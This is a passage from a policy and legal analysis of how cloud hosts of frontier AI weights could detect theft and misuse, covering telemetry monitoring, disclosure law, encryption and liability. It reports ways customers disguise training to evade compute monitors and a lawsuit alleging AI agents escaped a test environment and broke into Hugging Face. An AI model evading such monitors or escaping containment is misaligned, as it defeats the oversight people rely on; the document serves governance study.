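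Finally, a thief can rent from a host in a country without such rules, so Egan and Heim wanted the United States to seek matching rules abroad. Export licences offer a quicker route, because the government can make KYC a condition of receiving chips, as it did for H200s in January 2026. It has not set such a condition to address stolen models. Under the November rule, a data centre in Malaysia must find out whether a customer with 759 H100s has a Chinese parent. But the data centre can rent 16 H100s to a new company with no Chinese connection without asking what they are for.

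## How far may a host look at what its customers run?

A host that asks customers what they use its chips for must either trust their answers or check them. Heim and colleagues assign compute providers four roles, each of which requires a different amount of information about customers.

| Role | What the host does | Data it needs | Feasibility, as judged in 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Securer | Guards the building, machines and network | Mostly its own access and network logs | Good enough against opportunists, not against state-backed hackers |
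| Record keeper | Keeps information that regulators or investigators may need later | Customer details, bills and chip-hours | Hosts already do it |
| Verifier | Checks the customer's identity and whether a job is what the customer says it is | Identity documents, power use, traffic between machines and chip activity; for finer questions, code and data | Likely for a job's type and size, not for its content |
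| Enforcer | Limits or cuts off service | Account details; to stop one particular model, code or data | Easy for a whole account, not yet possible for one model |

A host can learn much about what its customers run from measurements it already has. In six interviews, commercial providers told Heim and colleagues that they often collected data on chip and network activity to improve their services. Billing records are the hardest of a host's records to falsify. They show the upper limit of the computing a customer could have done, but not whether the customer used it for one large training run, several small ones or a chatbot.

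Measurements can still reveal secrets. If Google could tell from power use when Anthropic had started a large training run, it would learn something valuable about a competitor without opening any of its files. Any rule that makes hosts collect such figures should therefore bar the host's own model developers from seeing them.

### Telling training from inference

Proposed rules on frontier models often apply only to training above a certain size, so a verifier needs to distinguish training from inference (running a finished model). In training, the chips make a prediction, work backwards to calculate how each weight should change, and update the weights. Inference stops at the prediction. The backward step takes about twice as much calculation as the prediction, so training uses roughly three times as much energy as inference on the same text.

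Three research teams tested ways of detecting this difference in 2026. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, used nine readings that Nvidia chips report, such as power, temperature and memory use. They ran 1,404 jobs on nine kinds of chip, and in 421 of them they tried to disguise training, for example by mixing it with inference or making it resemble cryptocurrency mining.

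In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a probe around the power cables of a single Nvidia H200 and took five-second recordings. They could recognize training by its weight update, because memory speed limits that step and the rest of the chip is mostly idle during it.

In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) simulated a meter on a whole data centre's electricity supply. Chips training one model together calculate at the same time and then pause to exchange results, about once a second. The building's power use rises and falls with this cycle, and their method follows the rhythm as it speeds up or slows down.

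| Test | Where the readings come from | Overall result | Hardest disguise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and Tajdari | The chip itself, once a second | 98.2% accuracy, with 3.06% false alarms | 43–87% detection when the evader had studied an earlier version of the detector |
| Gargiulo and Kulp | The chip's power cables, ten million times a second | 97% accuracy in separating training, inference and other work | 48–88% detection, or at least 98% with an extra rule |
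| Kimpson and colleagues | The building's supply, at least twice a second | At least 96% of undisguised training detected, with 1% false alarms | 87% of runs detected within a day |

The three methods suit different hosting arrangements. Under infrastructure as a service, the host can take readings directly from the chips. A bare-metal customer might forge those readings, but the host could still put a probe on the power cables. A colocation landlord may have only the building's meter. Kimpson and colleagues assumed that one job used 90% of the AI equipment's peak power, which is plausible on a campus built for one developer but not in a data centre with hundreds of tenants.

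When training is rare, even a false-alarm rate of a few per cent can mean that most alarms are false. Suppose 100 of a host's 10,000 jobs are training. If Rahman and Tajdari's rates held for whole jobs, the detector would catch 99 of the 100 and wrongly flag about 303 others, so about three alarms in four would be false. Heim and colleagues had the same worry about an earlier 5% error rate, because of the possible consequences of a false report to a regulator. They suggest looking only at customers with enough chips to train a frontier model, asking those customers to declare what they are running, and investigating when the measurements don't match the declarations.

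Customers can disguise training, but doing so slows it or requires more computing. Gargiulo and Kulp's four methods of evasion slowed training by 28% to 69%. In Kimpson and colleagues' study, only extreme variation in the amount of work per step often evaded the detector, and in a small experiment, training with that variation took 93% to 267% more computing to produce an equally good model. Their power traces were synthetic, however, and they warn that legitimate jobs with a regular rhythm, such as large batches of inference, could also trigger the detector.

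*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that the distinction between training and inference may stop being a reliable boundary for regulation as models gain more of their ability from heavy computing during inference. This distinction is already little help in detecting theft, because a thief who runs stolen weights is doing inference, like many honest customers.

### What a US host may disclose

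The Stored Communications Act of 1986 limits what American hosts may tell others about their customers. According to an archived U.S. Department of Justice manual, the Act covers providers of electronic communication services, such as email, and of remote computing services. Remote computing means storing or processing data for the public, which describes AWS well. A landlord that supplies only a building would fall outside the Act, and a host that built a campus for a single developer could argue that it was not serving the public.

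The Act generally forbids a covered provider from knowingly disclosing the contents of what it stores. According to *Uncertainty in the Cloud*, an article by the law firm Carlton Fields, anyone harmed by a violation can sue, and a company that discloses information in compliance with the Act is immune. The exceptions include the customer's consent, the protection of the provider's own rights or property, and emergencies in which someone could die or be seriously injured. A host that found another company's stolen weights in a customer's account could not easily use the property exception, because the weights do not belong to the host.

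The rule is different for records such as names and chip-hours. A provider may give them to a private company, but it generally may not give them to the government without the customer's consent, legal process or an emergency. A host that suspected a customer of running stolen weights could therefore tell the developer who the customer was more easily than it could tell the FBI, if its contract allowed either. A provider acting as the record keeper that Heim and colleagues describe would need a statute before it could routinely report to regulators.

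The Stored Communications Act does not stop a host from looking at files on its own machines, but contracts do, such as CoreWeave's with OpenAI. The Act also does not always require a warrant when the government demands a customer's content. In *Installing a Content Patch in the Stored Communications Act*, Pell and Salgado (2026) want Congress to replace the Act's patchwork of exceptions with a single warrant rule.

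### When the government makes the host look

The Fourth Amendment prohibits unreasonable searches by the government, not by private companies. But a company can become the government's agent if it searches mainly to help the government. In *Compute Monitoring*, Lu (2025) uses cases about images of child sexual abuse to examine when that would happen to a cloud provider.

American law requires online services to report child sexual abuse images they find, but not to search for them. In 2020 the Sixth Circuit held that Google was not a government agent when it scanned customers' files for known images, because no law compelled the scan. Another appeals court accepted Facebook's explanation that it monitored for its own business reasons.

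Lu concludes that a host could probably report large training runs it already knew about without becoming a government agent. A law that made it search customers' files for dangerous models would be much more vulnerable to legal challenge. Hosts do not publicly claim to inspect the models their customers train, so a host that started after such a law took effect could hardly claim to be doing so for its own reasons. A host that chose to scan for stolen weights before any law required it would have a better argument, because its reputation as a custodian depends on preventing theft.

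Lu also distinguishes content from usage figures. People generally lose Fourth Amendment protection for information they give to a company, under a doctrine the Supreme Court applied to dialled telephone numbers in 1979. Lu expects this doctrine to leave chip-hours and similar records unprotected, while encrypted files would stay protected because the customer has taken steps to hide them.

The Supreme Court strengthened the second half of that argument on June 29, 2026, in *Chatrie v. United States*. The court held, 6–3, that police investigating a robbery conducted a search when they obtained location records from Google for every phone near the scene. According to the law firm WilmerHale's *The Fourth Amendment Moves to the Cloud* (2026), Justice Kagan compared the records to emails, documents and photographs that a user "reasonably views as his own" even on Google's servers. A developer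 could argue that it reasonably views its weights as its own, even on a cloud provider's servers.

The comparison is limited because the court was concerned with the intimate details of a person's movements, whereas weights are a company's commercial asset. The court also left the 1979 ruling in place. Justice Gorsuch would have asked instead whether the government had searched a person's "papers or effects". This property test may suit weights better, but it would also bring back the dispute over whether weights are property.

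The government's access to usage records is also limited, because the host has its own rights in them. In 2015 the Supreme Court struck down a Los Angeles ordinance that made hotels show their guest registers to police on demand, because it gave hotels no chance to challenge a demand before complying. A law requiring hosts to hand over usage records would need to give hosts that chance.

Lu's other constitutional argument is that forcing a provider to write software that defeats its own encryption would be compelled speech, which the First Amendment restricts. This argument is weaker, because the FBI's 2016 attempt to make Apple unlock a dead attacker's iPhone ended before the courts settled the question, and many judges distinguish code that expresses ideas from code that only performs a function.

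### Confidentiality in Europe

Under European data-protection law, a host that stores personal data for a customer may use it only on the customer's documented instructions, unless the law requires otherwise, and must bind its staff to confidentiality. The law gives much less protection to information about companies, so Heim and colleagues expect it to interfere little with oversight of a few corporate developers. Individuals who rent servers in their own names, including thieves, have more protection than companies such as OpenAI.

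The EU's Digital Services Act more directly bars governments from imposing a general obligation on hosting companies, including cloud providers, to monitor what customers store or to look for illegal activity. A member state therefore could not order every host to scan all its customers for stolen weights, but it could issue an order about a particular account. A host that becomes aware of a suspected crime threatening someone's life or safety must still tell the authorities.

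American and European duties can also conflict. The US CLOUD Act lets American authorities demand data that American providers store abroad. Pervaiz (2026) notes that the definitions in the Stored Communications Act still shape the CLOUD Act's reach. The EU's Data Act requires cloud providers to prevent foreign governments from obtaining non-personal data held in the EU when that would conflict with European law. An American host with a developer's weights in Frankfurt might be unable to comply with both laws.

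### The conflict between encryption and monitoring

Confidential computing, which keeps data encrypted while chips process it, protects a developer's weights from the host's staff, but it hides a thief's copy equally well. Suppose a thief rents two servers with this protection, uploads one encrypted terabyte and runs a stolen model for a criminal group. The host sees a paid bill, a large upload and two busy machines. Even a detector that always recognized inference could not distinguish the thief from an honest company running a freely available model.

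If customers' files are unencrypted, the host could compare them with a list of digital fingerprints supplied by developers, much as Google compares images with known ones. But a thief could defeat this check by altering a single weight, which would change an ordinary fingerprint. The host could instead put test questions to each customer's model and look for answers that resemble those of a known model, but this would interfere with every honest customer's work.

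Encryption would therefore do little to reduce a host's ability to detect a careful thief running stolen weights, though the host would lose the chance to catch careless ones. That loss is reasonable to accept in order to protect the original weights, since preventing a theft at the first host also prevents the misuse at the second.

The loss is greater for other kinds of misuse, such as a customer using a legally obtained model to hunt for flaws in other companies' software. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) distinguishes hosts that run the model for the customer from those that only rent out machines. A host that runs the model can use an automated filter and keep particular logs only when the filter strongly indicates misuse. When customers run their own models, according to the paper, checking content might require advances in confidential computing,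 and heavy use alone probably would not stand out.

Some monitoring tools could help a thief. Gargiulo and Kulp note that other researchers have used physical emissions from chips to recover a model's architecture and weights. A fast probe on a developer's power cables might therefore expose what encryption was meant to protect. Readings taken only once a second are safer for machines that hold frontier weights.

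### Signed reports from the hardware

Chips produce signed statements for confidential computing, and a regulator could use these to learn about a job without seeing its data. Lu favours reports limited to how much computing a customer used and where. The signed statements can also identify the model. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) describes a Microsoft service whose published policy lists the approved versions of the model and its software, so that outsiders can check them.

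Rahman and Tajdari say trustworthy usage reports would need readings that nobody with control of the machine can alter, signatures that prevent someone from substituting old readings for new ones, and protection for the monitoring software. A customer might also cheat without touching the hardware. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) describes users who overstate how much computing a declared job needed, which could leave room for undeclared work.

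Customers would give up some commercial secrecy, and regulators, like developers, would have to trust the chip's manufacturer. The signed reports would be better at showing that an honest developer followed the rules than at finding a thief. If a thief had changed the weights slightly, the report would show an unknown model, as it would for a start-up's newly trained model. A host could refuse every model not on an approved list, but whoever kept the list would be licensing all new models.

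### Checks by a third party

An auditor can test a model that the host may not inspect. *Attestable Audits* (2025) proposes running the auditor's test and the developer's model inside secure hardware, so that the auditor can verify the result without seeing the weights. This would let a developer prove to a regulator that the model on a host's machines had passed a safety test.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes a method for recording the traffic that enters and leaves a group of machines. Inspectors could later use the record to check what the operator had declared. The method does not find undeclared machines.

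Audits take time and money and give another organisation access to sensitive evidence. They also depend on cooperation, which a thief will not offer.

### Acting only on notice

If a host had to act only after being notified, it would not need to search anyone's files. A developer that found its model being sold, or a service whose answers closely resembled its model's, would tell the host. The host would then freeze the servers without deleting anything and preserve its records until a court or agency decided what to do.

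Europe already has much of this. Under the Digital Services Act, hosts must accept notices of illegal content, and a host that ignores a clear and well-supported notice can lose its protection from liability. Stolen weights would probably count as illegal content, because using a stolen trade secret is unlawful. The nearest American procedure covers copyright infringement, and since copyright in weights is doubtful, a developer might not be able to use it. Some contracts would also prevent a host from acting on a notice. CoreWeave's contract with OpenAI does not let it suspend service on a private accusation, so a law would have to override that term.

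This approach gives up early detection. A thief could run the model for months before the developer noticed, and if the thief never offered it to outsiders, the developer might never send a notice. Developers could also use false notices to disrupt smaller rivals. The law could require a sworn statement, limit a freeze to a few days unless there is an order, and make the sender pay for damage caused by a dishonest claim.

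If a developer accuses a customer of running stolen weights and the customer's workload is encrypted, the host can freeze the servers but cannot tell whether the accusation is true. Secure hardware could check by comparing the developer's weights with the customer's and releasing only the result. This goes beyond *Attestable Audits*, which tests a model against benchmarks, and the comparison would have to recognise weights that a thief had altered. If it worked, an innocent customer could clear itself without showing its model to the host or the developer.

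## Who should pay when hosted weights are stolen?

Some thefts will succeed however well hosts check, report and freeze. The hosting contract divides the developer's loss between the two companies and usually caps the host's share. It does not cover the money, property or lives that other people lose when a thief attacks them with the model.

A contract binds only the companies that sign it. If a thief used a stolen OpenAI model to attack a hospital, the hospital could not sue under CoreWeave's agreement with OpenAI, whatever CoreWeave promised there about security. It would have to rely on tort law, which covers wrongs outside contract, mainly negligence. The agreement's liability cap would not bind the hospital, so in principle it could claim its whole loss from CoreWeave.

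### What an outsider would have to prove

*Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) explains that American tort law requires everyone to take reasonable care not to injure other people or damage their property. A company owes this duty to anyone its activities foreseeably put at risk. The paper applies the duty to developers, including when they store a model carelessly, and leaves cloud providers to future work. Extending the duty to a cloud provider takes little further argument when the provider stores the weights.

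Courts have often refused to extend liability to others when a criminal did the harm. In *Hamilton v. Beretta* (2001), the New York Court of Appeals held that handgun makers owed no duty to people shot with illegally obtained guns. The court worried about the number of possible claimants and the weak connection between any one manufacturer and any one victim. A host would make the same argument about a thief's victims. But a host still controls the machines when the weights are stolen, whereas the gun makers had given up control of their guns by selling them.

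Cases about dangerous things that owners failed to lock up are closer. In *Richards v. Stanley* (1954), the California Supreme Court held that a car owner who left the key in the ignition owed no duty to someone the thief injured on the road. A year later, in *Richardson v. Ham*, it let people sue the owners of an unlocked bulldozer that some young men had started after drinking and could not stop. The court thought a runaway bulldozer dangerous enough to justify a duty it would not impose on every careless motorist. An outsider would argue that a frontier model in a criminal's hands is more like the bulldozer than the car.

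The outsider must also show that the host's carelessness caused the harm, even though a criminal came in between. In *Bridges v. Kentucky Stone* (1981), a man stole dynamite from a stone company and used it three weeks later to bomb a home more than a hundred miles away. The Indiana Supreme Court held that his crime was too remote from the company's careless storage. According to van der Merwe and colleagues, the modern trend is to excuse the defendant only if the misuse was unforeseeable, and AI companies' own warnings about misuse make unforeseeability harder to argue. A host can plainly foresee theft, since its security is meant to prevent it. Courts could disagree about whether a host can also foresee a later attack in another country, which is a second crime.

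The facts may be harder to establish than the law. The hospital would need evidence that its attacker used this model, that the copy came from this host, and that the attacker could not have done the same with a freely available model. Van der Merwe and colleagues note that a victim may never learn that an attacker used AI at all. A thief running a private copy leaves no account records with the developer. As freely available models improve, it also becomes harder to show that the attacker needed the stolen one.

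The economic loss rule also stops many strangers from recovering purely financial losses. After part of a Madison Avenue office tower's wall collapsed in 1997 and the city closed nearby streets, New York's highest court refused to let a delicatessen recover its lost sales. California's highest court ruled similarly in 2019 against businesses that lost customers during a gas leak near Los Angeles. The rule would not bar a claim by the family of a patient killed in an attack on a hospital, but it would probably bar claims by a company that lost a week's sales or a bank that lost its money. Most cyberattacks cause financial losses, so the rule could exclude most of a thief's victims.

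### Amazon and the Capital One breach

The best-known American test of a cloud provider's duty to outsiders began in 2019, when a former Amazon engineer stole data on about 98 million Americans who had applied for Capital One credit cards. The bank kept the data on AWS, and most applicants had no reason to think about Amazon.

The bank and its host may both have been to blame. The hacker apparently got in through a "misconfigured firewall", which the bank was responsible for configuring under the shared responsibility model. But Fortune (2019) reported that some experts, including a security manager at Cloudflare, also faulted AWS's setup. Senators Wyden and Warren asked the Federal Trade Commission to investigate whether Amazon had unfairly failed to protect its services against server-side request forgery, an attack that tricks a server into making requests for the intruder (Office of Senator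 Ron Wyden, *Wyden and Warren to FTC*). They published an email that they said showed Amazon already knew of the problem.

Capital One's customers sued both the bank and its cloud provider, Amazon, over the hack. On September 18, 2020, Judge Anthony Trenga of the federal court in Alexandria, Virginia, let negligence, unjust enrichment and contract claims against the two companies proceed in part or in full, Mealey's (2020) reported. Bloomberg Law's *Amazon Can't Avoid Consumer Claims From Capital One Cloud Hack* (2020) noted that the case raised questions about Amazon's liability to the bank's customers, with whom it had an indirect relationship.

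Amazon then joined Capital One in asking Trenga to reconsider. Capital One argued that Virginia negligence law had so far covered only physical injury, according to Bloomberg Law's *Amazon Joins Capital One to Question Court’s Cloud Hack Ruling* (2020). Trenga refused, but in 2021 he sent the Virginia Supreme Court two questions, which Privacy World's *Breaking News in Capital One Data Breach Litigation* (2021) reproduces. He asked whether the economic loss rule barred the negligence claims and, if not, whether Capital One had a duty to protect personal information, either independently of any contract or because it had voluntarily assumed that duty.

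The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Virginia never decided whether Amazon should pay for the Capital One data breach, according to its *Order and Judgment Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2022). Amazon asked for judgment without a trial. The customers argued that it should have secured its networks and known about the threats to the bank's data, according to MLex's *Plaintiffs argue Amazon, Capital One can't escape data breach case* (2021). Judge Trenga heard a full day of argument in September 2021, but the parties settled that December, before he ruled.

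Moore & Van Allen's *Capital One Reaches $190 Million Settlement* called the deal one of the largest in consolidated data-breach litigation, though it came to less than $2 a person before legal fees. Trenga's 2020 ruling shows that a host may be unable to get an outsider's negligence claim dismissed at the outset, but no court found that Amazon owed Capital One's customers a duty or had breached one.

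Other judges have disagreed about whether such claims can proceed. In October 2020 a federal judge in Maryland let consumers pursue five of six test claims against an outside contractor, identified in the court's opinion as Accenture, over a breach at the hotel company Marriott (Mealey's, 2020). In 2024 a federal judge in California found it plausible that Accellion, whose clients used its file-transfer product to send personal data, owed a duty of care to those clients' consumers (Inside Class Actions' *California Federal Court Finds Plaintiffs Plausibly Alleged That Cloud Solution Company Owed* (2024)). But an Ontario judge threw out a proposed class action against Capital One and AWS over the Capital One breach as "doomed to fail" (Canadian Lawyer's *Del Giudice v. Thompson*).

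These rulings help victims of a stolen model less than they first appear to, because those victims could be anyone and the host would hold nothing of theirs, whereas Capital One's customers were a known group whose information was on Amazon's machines. But a stolen model could lead to deaths or physical damage, and negligence law protects strangers from those harms much more readily than from a leak of credit-card applications.

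An outsider might also find it easier to argue that the developer had assumed a duty than that the host had. CoreWeave made its security promises to OpenAI in a private contract, so an outsider would struggle to show reliance on them. Anthropic published its 2025 promise to protect its weights and presented it as a safeguard against catastrophic harm to the public.

### California's suit against OpenAI

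A state can avoid some of these obstacles by suing on the public's behalf. On November 16, 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco over the break-in at Hugging Face. His office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* is based on the state's unfair competition law and on public nuisance, which covers conduct that interferes with the rights of a whole community.

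Bonta calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI used a flawed environment, without proper oversight, to test models it knew were dangerous. He alleges that OpenAI missed or ignored signs in the preceding weeks that its agents had escaped, and that it has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. He also accuses it of misleading the public about its safeguards and obstructing his investigation. He argues that the public should not have to pay to protect itself from AI companies' unsafe experiments.

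An OpenAI spokesperson said California's lawsuit appeared to single out one company over a problem every major AI lab had identified, according to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026). The company pointed to its published reports and stronger safeguards. No court has ruled on the allegations.

Bonta wants the court to order changes, impose penalties and make OpenAI give up profits from the practices. He need not prove that OpenAI owed a duty to each victim, but compensation for victims is not among the main remedies he seeks. Advocacy organisations also sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX in November. Platkin LLP's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), filed on their behalf, seeks only an injunction. Florida's attorney general had already filed a broader case against OpenAI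 over harm to ChatGPT users, with claims for negligence and strict liability as well as public nuisance, according to ABA Journal's *Florida AG brings 'first-in-the-nation state-led lawsuit' against OpenAI and its CEO*.

None of these suits concerns stolen weights, and Google and SpaceX are being sued as developers, although both also host Anthropic's models. A state could adapt Bonta's theory to a host by arguing that the host's poor security endangers everyone a thief might attack. Courts disagree about how far public nuisance extends. In 2017, a California appeals court upheld an order making paint companies pay to deal with lead paint in homes, while Oklahoma's Supreme Court rejected a similar claim over opioids in 2021. A host would argue that it never promoted or sold the weights and that it lost them to a criminal.

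### Who has a reason to buy a safeguard?

Liability also affects how much hosts spend on preventing theft. Suppose a host has a 3% chance each year of having a frontier model's weights stolen. Limiting outgoing traffic and hiring more staff to monitor it would cost $20 million a year and reduce the chance to 1%. Also adding confidential computing and tighter physical security would cost another $60 million a year and reduce the chance to 0.5%.

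As in the earlier contract example, a theft costs the developer $1.41 billion, and the host's liability is capped at $900 million. Assume that the developer can recover the full $900 million and that one theft in ten leads to an attack that costs outsiders $200 billion, an average of $20 billion per theft. These figures are illustrative.

| Whose loss | Average loss per theft | Yearly saving from the network upgrade ($20 million) | Yearly saving from the hardware upgrade ($60 million) |
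|---|---|---|---|
| Host, up to its cap | $900 million | $18 million | $4.5 million |
| Developer, before the host pays it anything | $1.41 billion | $28.2 million | $7.05 million |
| Outsiders | $20 billion | $400 million | $100 million |

Each saving is the loss multiplied by the reduction in the yearly chance of theft. For the host, the network upgrade saves 2% of $900 million, or $18 million. That is less than the upgrade costs, so the host has no reason to buy it alone.

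The developer would not pay for the whole upgrade either if it could count on recovering damages up to the cap, because a theft would then cost it $510 million and the upgrade would save it only $10.2 million a year. Together, the companies would save $28.2 million by spending $20 million, so both would come out ahead if the developer contributed $5 million a year. CoreWeave's contract with OpenAI already allows such a deal. If a hosting contract instead excluded most of the developer's losses and the host owed only $10 million, the developer would have reason to pay for nearly all of the upgrade.

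Bargaining would not lead to the hardware upgrade. The upgrade would cost $60 million and save the two companies together about $7 million a year. Outsiders would save $100 million a year, but there are far too many of them to negotiate with the host, and most do not know they are at risk.

That conclusion depends on how much outsiders lose. The hardware upgrade is worth buying only if a theft causes more than $12 billion in total losses on average. The 2017 NotPetya attack, among the most expensive cyberattacks on record, cost about $10 billion by the US government's estimate. The case for the upgrade therefore depends on a small chance of something much worse, such as a biological attack.

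Courts sometimes reason similarly. Learned Hand, who decided *The T.J. Hooper*, later wrote in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947) that a precaution is due when it costs less than the probability of the harm multiplied by the size of the harm. Under that test, and on the figures above, a host that skipped the hardware upgrade would be negligent towards outsiders. In a real case nobody would know the probabilities, and a jury would have to judge them after the disaster.

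### Negligence developed by the courts

In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, Ramakrishnan defends negligence as the main basis for AI liability. He argues that it covers harms other rules would miss, including those that follow when a company fails to secure a model against theft. Product liability fits a stolen model badly because nobody sold it. Negligence also lets courts weigh the benefits of a useful technology that strict liability may suppress. His article concerns developers, but the general duty of care also applies to hosts.

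He wants courts to extend that duty to financial and emotional harm when a model behaves much as a human wrongdoer would, and to let juries infer carelessness from a clear malfunction. Neither change would help a thief's victims much, because a model that follows a thief's instructions has not malfunctioned. A court could adapt the second change by letting a jury infer carelessness when a host failed to notice a bulk copy of the weights leaving its network.

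Ramakrishnan concedes that liability also discourages developers from investigating and disclosing risks, and he calls liability on its own inadequate and in some respects perverse. He therefore proposes regulation that makes companies investigate. Hosts have a similar incentive not to look for flaws, because hiring people to attack their systems creates a written list that a claimant can use later. Compulsory testing and reporting would remove much of that incentive.

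Slow litigation is harder to fix. Capital One's customers litigated for more than two years without learning whether Amazon owed them a duty, and van der Merwe and colleagues note that most viable claims settle before judgment. But they argue that the threat of a long lawsuit can change a company's behaviour, and that courts can adapt to new technology case by case while regulators fall behind. The threat may be too weak to change hosts' behaviour. If victims could prove their claims after only one attack in five, the host would save about $20 million a year in expected damages by buying the $60 million hardware upgrade, so it would have little reason to buy it.

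### Strict liability for hosts and users

Porcaro, who teaches law at Duke University, proposes treating advanced AI like blasting with dynamite, an activity so hazardous that whoever does it pays for the harm it causes, however careful they were. Courts would then not need to decide what reasonable care requires in a field that changes every few months. A hosting provider and a model's user might be jointly and severally liable, so a victim could collect the whole amount from either.

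Under Porcaro's proposal, the host would usually pay everything after a theft, because the user is the thief, whom the victim may never find. But the proposal treats the host as the company whose machines are used to run or test the model. That may be the company that rented chips to the thief, in which case the company that lost the weights would pay nothing. The rule would give every seller of computing power a strong reason to check its customers, but a legislature would have to extend it to cover custody.

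Porcaro accepts that courts have traditionally reserved strict liability for activities that threaten physical harm, but he thinks courts could extend the doctrine or a state could legislate. Van der Merwe and colleagues add that courts hesitate to apply strict liability to new kinds of activity.

Even a clear statute could push weights toward hosts with less reason to protect them. A company cannot pay more than it owns. If hosts were fully liable to outsiders, buying the hardware upgrade would save a host worth $2 trillion about $105 million a year in expected payments, so it would buy it. A host worth $50 billion could lose no more than that, so the upgrade would save it only about $29 million a year and it would not buy it. Large, careful hosts might charge more to hold weights, or refuse them. A developer short of chips could then turn to a smaller company with less to lose, or to a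 thinly funded subsidiary of a large one.

Having fewer hosts is not necessarily bad, because every additional copy gives thieves another target. To stop the move towards hosts with less money, a legislature could make the developer jointly liable with its host. A developer that had to pay whatever its host could not would inspect the host more carefully and gain less from picking a cheap one. This works only to the extent that the developer can pay. Ramakrishnan's concern that strict liability suppresses useful services also remains, although a host can recover some of the cost by raising its prices.

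### A safe harbour for hosts that meet a standard

A statute could instead protect hosts that meet a security standard from some or all negligence claims. Ohio has similarly given companies that suffer data breaches a defence to certain claims since 2018, if their security programme follows a recognised framework. For hosts of frontier weights, the standard could require the hardware upgrade in the example and protection against intelligence agencies.

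A host would pay $60 million a year for the safe harbour only if it expected to pay more without it. If outsiders almost never win in court, the safe harbour is worth almost nothing. A legislature would therefore have to give outsiders a claim they could realistically win before offering hosts a safe harbour from it.

Unless the law provides an exemption, courts usually treat compliance with regulations as necessary but not sufficient to avoid liability, and van der Merwe and colleagues advise legislatures to be cautious about creating one. An exempt certified host would have no reason to do more than the standard required, and the standard, like a security level named in a contract, could soon be out of date. People harmed after weights were stolen from a certified host might also receive nothing.

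Lawmakers could meet much of this criticism by narrowing the protection. Certificates could expire after a year, and renewal could depend on new attack tests. The safe harbour could limit damages for ordinary negligence and exclude gross negligence. It could also protect only hosts that report a theft on time, which would give them a reason to disclose thefts that ordinary liability encourages them to hide.

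### Compulsory insurance

Insurance could ensure there is money to pay victims. The American model is the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which covers nuclear power. Each reactor's operator must buy private insurance, and after a serious accident all the operators contribute to a common pool, which now brings the total to about $16 billion. In *Catastrophic Liability*, Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) propose borrowing from the Act for frontier AI. They note that nuclear operators remain liable for harm by third parties if their own security was inadequate. People harmed by a thief's use of stolen weights would want the same rule for hosts. One of the paper's authors works for Hugging Face, which is itself a host.

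An insurer with its own money at risk would inspect the host and charge less for better security. If it charged a host without the hardware upgrade $100 million more a year, the host would buy the upgrade. But insurers set prices from past losses, and hardly any frontier models have been stolen from hosts. Insurers also avoid covering losses that could ruin them. Since 2023, Lloyd's of London has required its cyber policies to exclude some state-backed attacks, and states are among the most likely thieves of weights.

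Hosts could share the losses from a theft through a pool that they pay into afterward, as nuclear reactor operators do, so nobody would need to predict the exact cost in advance. Each host would also have a reason to press the others for better security. The pool would have to cover theft by states, and because a few large companies host most frontier weights, each might owe a great deal at once.

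Kierans and colleagues observe that a cap on liability does not reduce the harm. A pool the size of the nuclear industry's would cover about 8% of the $200 billion in damage from the example attack. Under the Price-Anderson Act, Congress must consider what further help to give if an accident exhausts the nuclear pool. A similar commitment for stolen weights would make taxpayers the insurers of last resort and give the government a financial reason to inspect the hosts.
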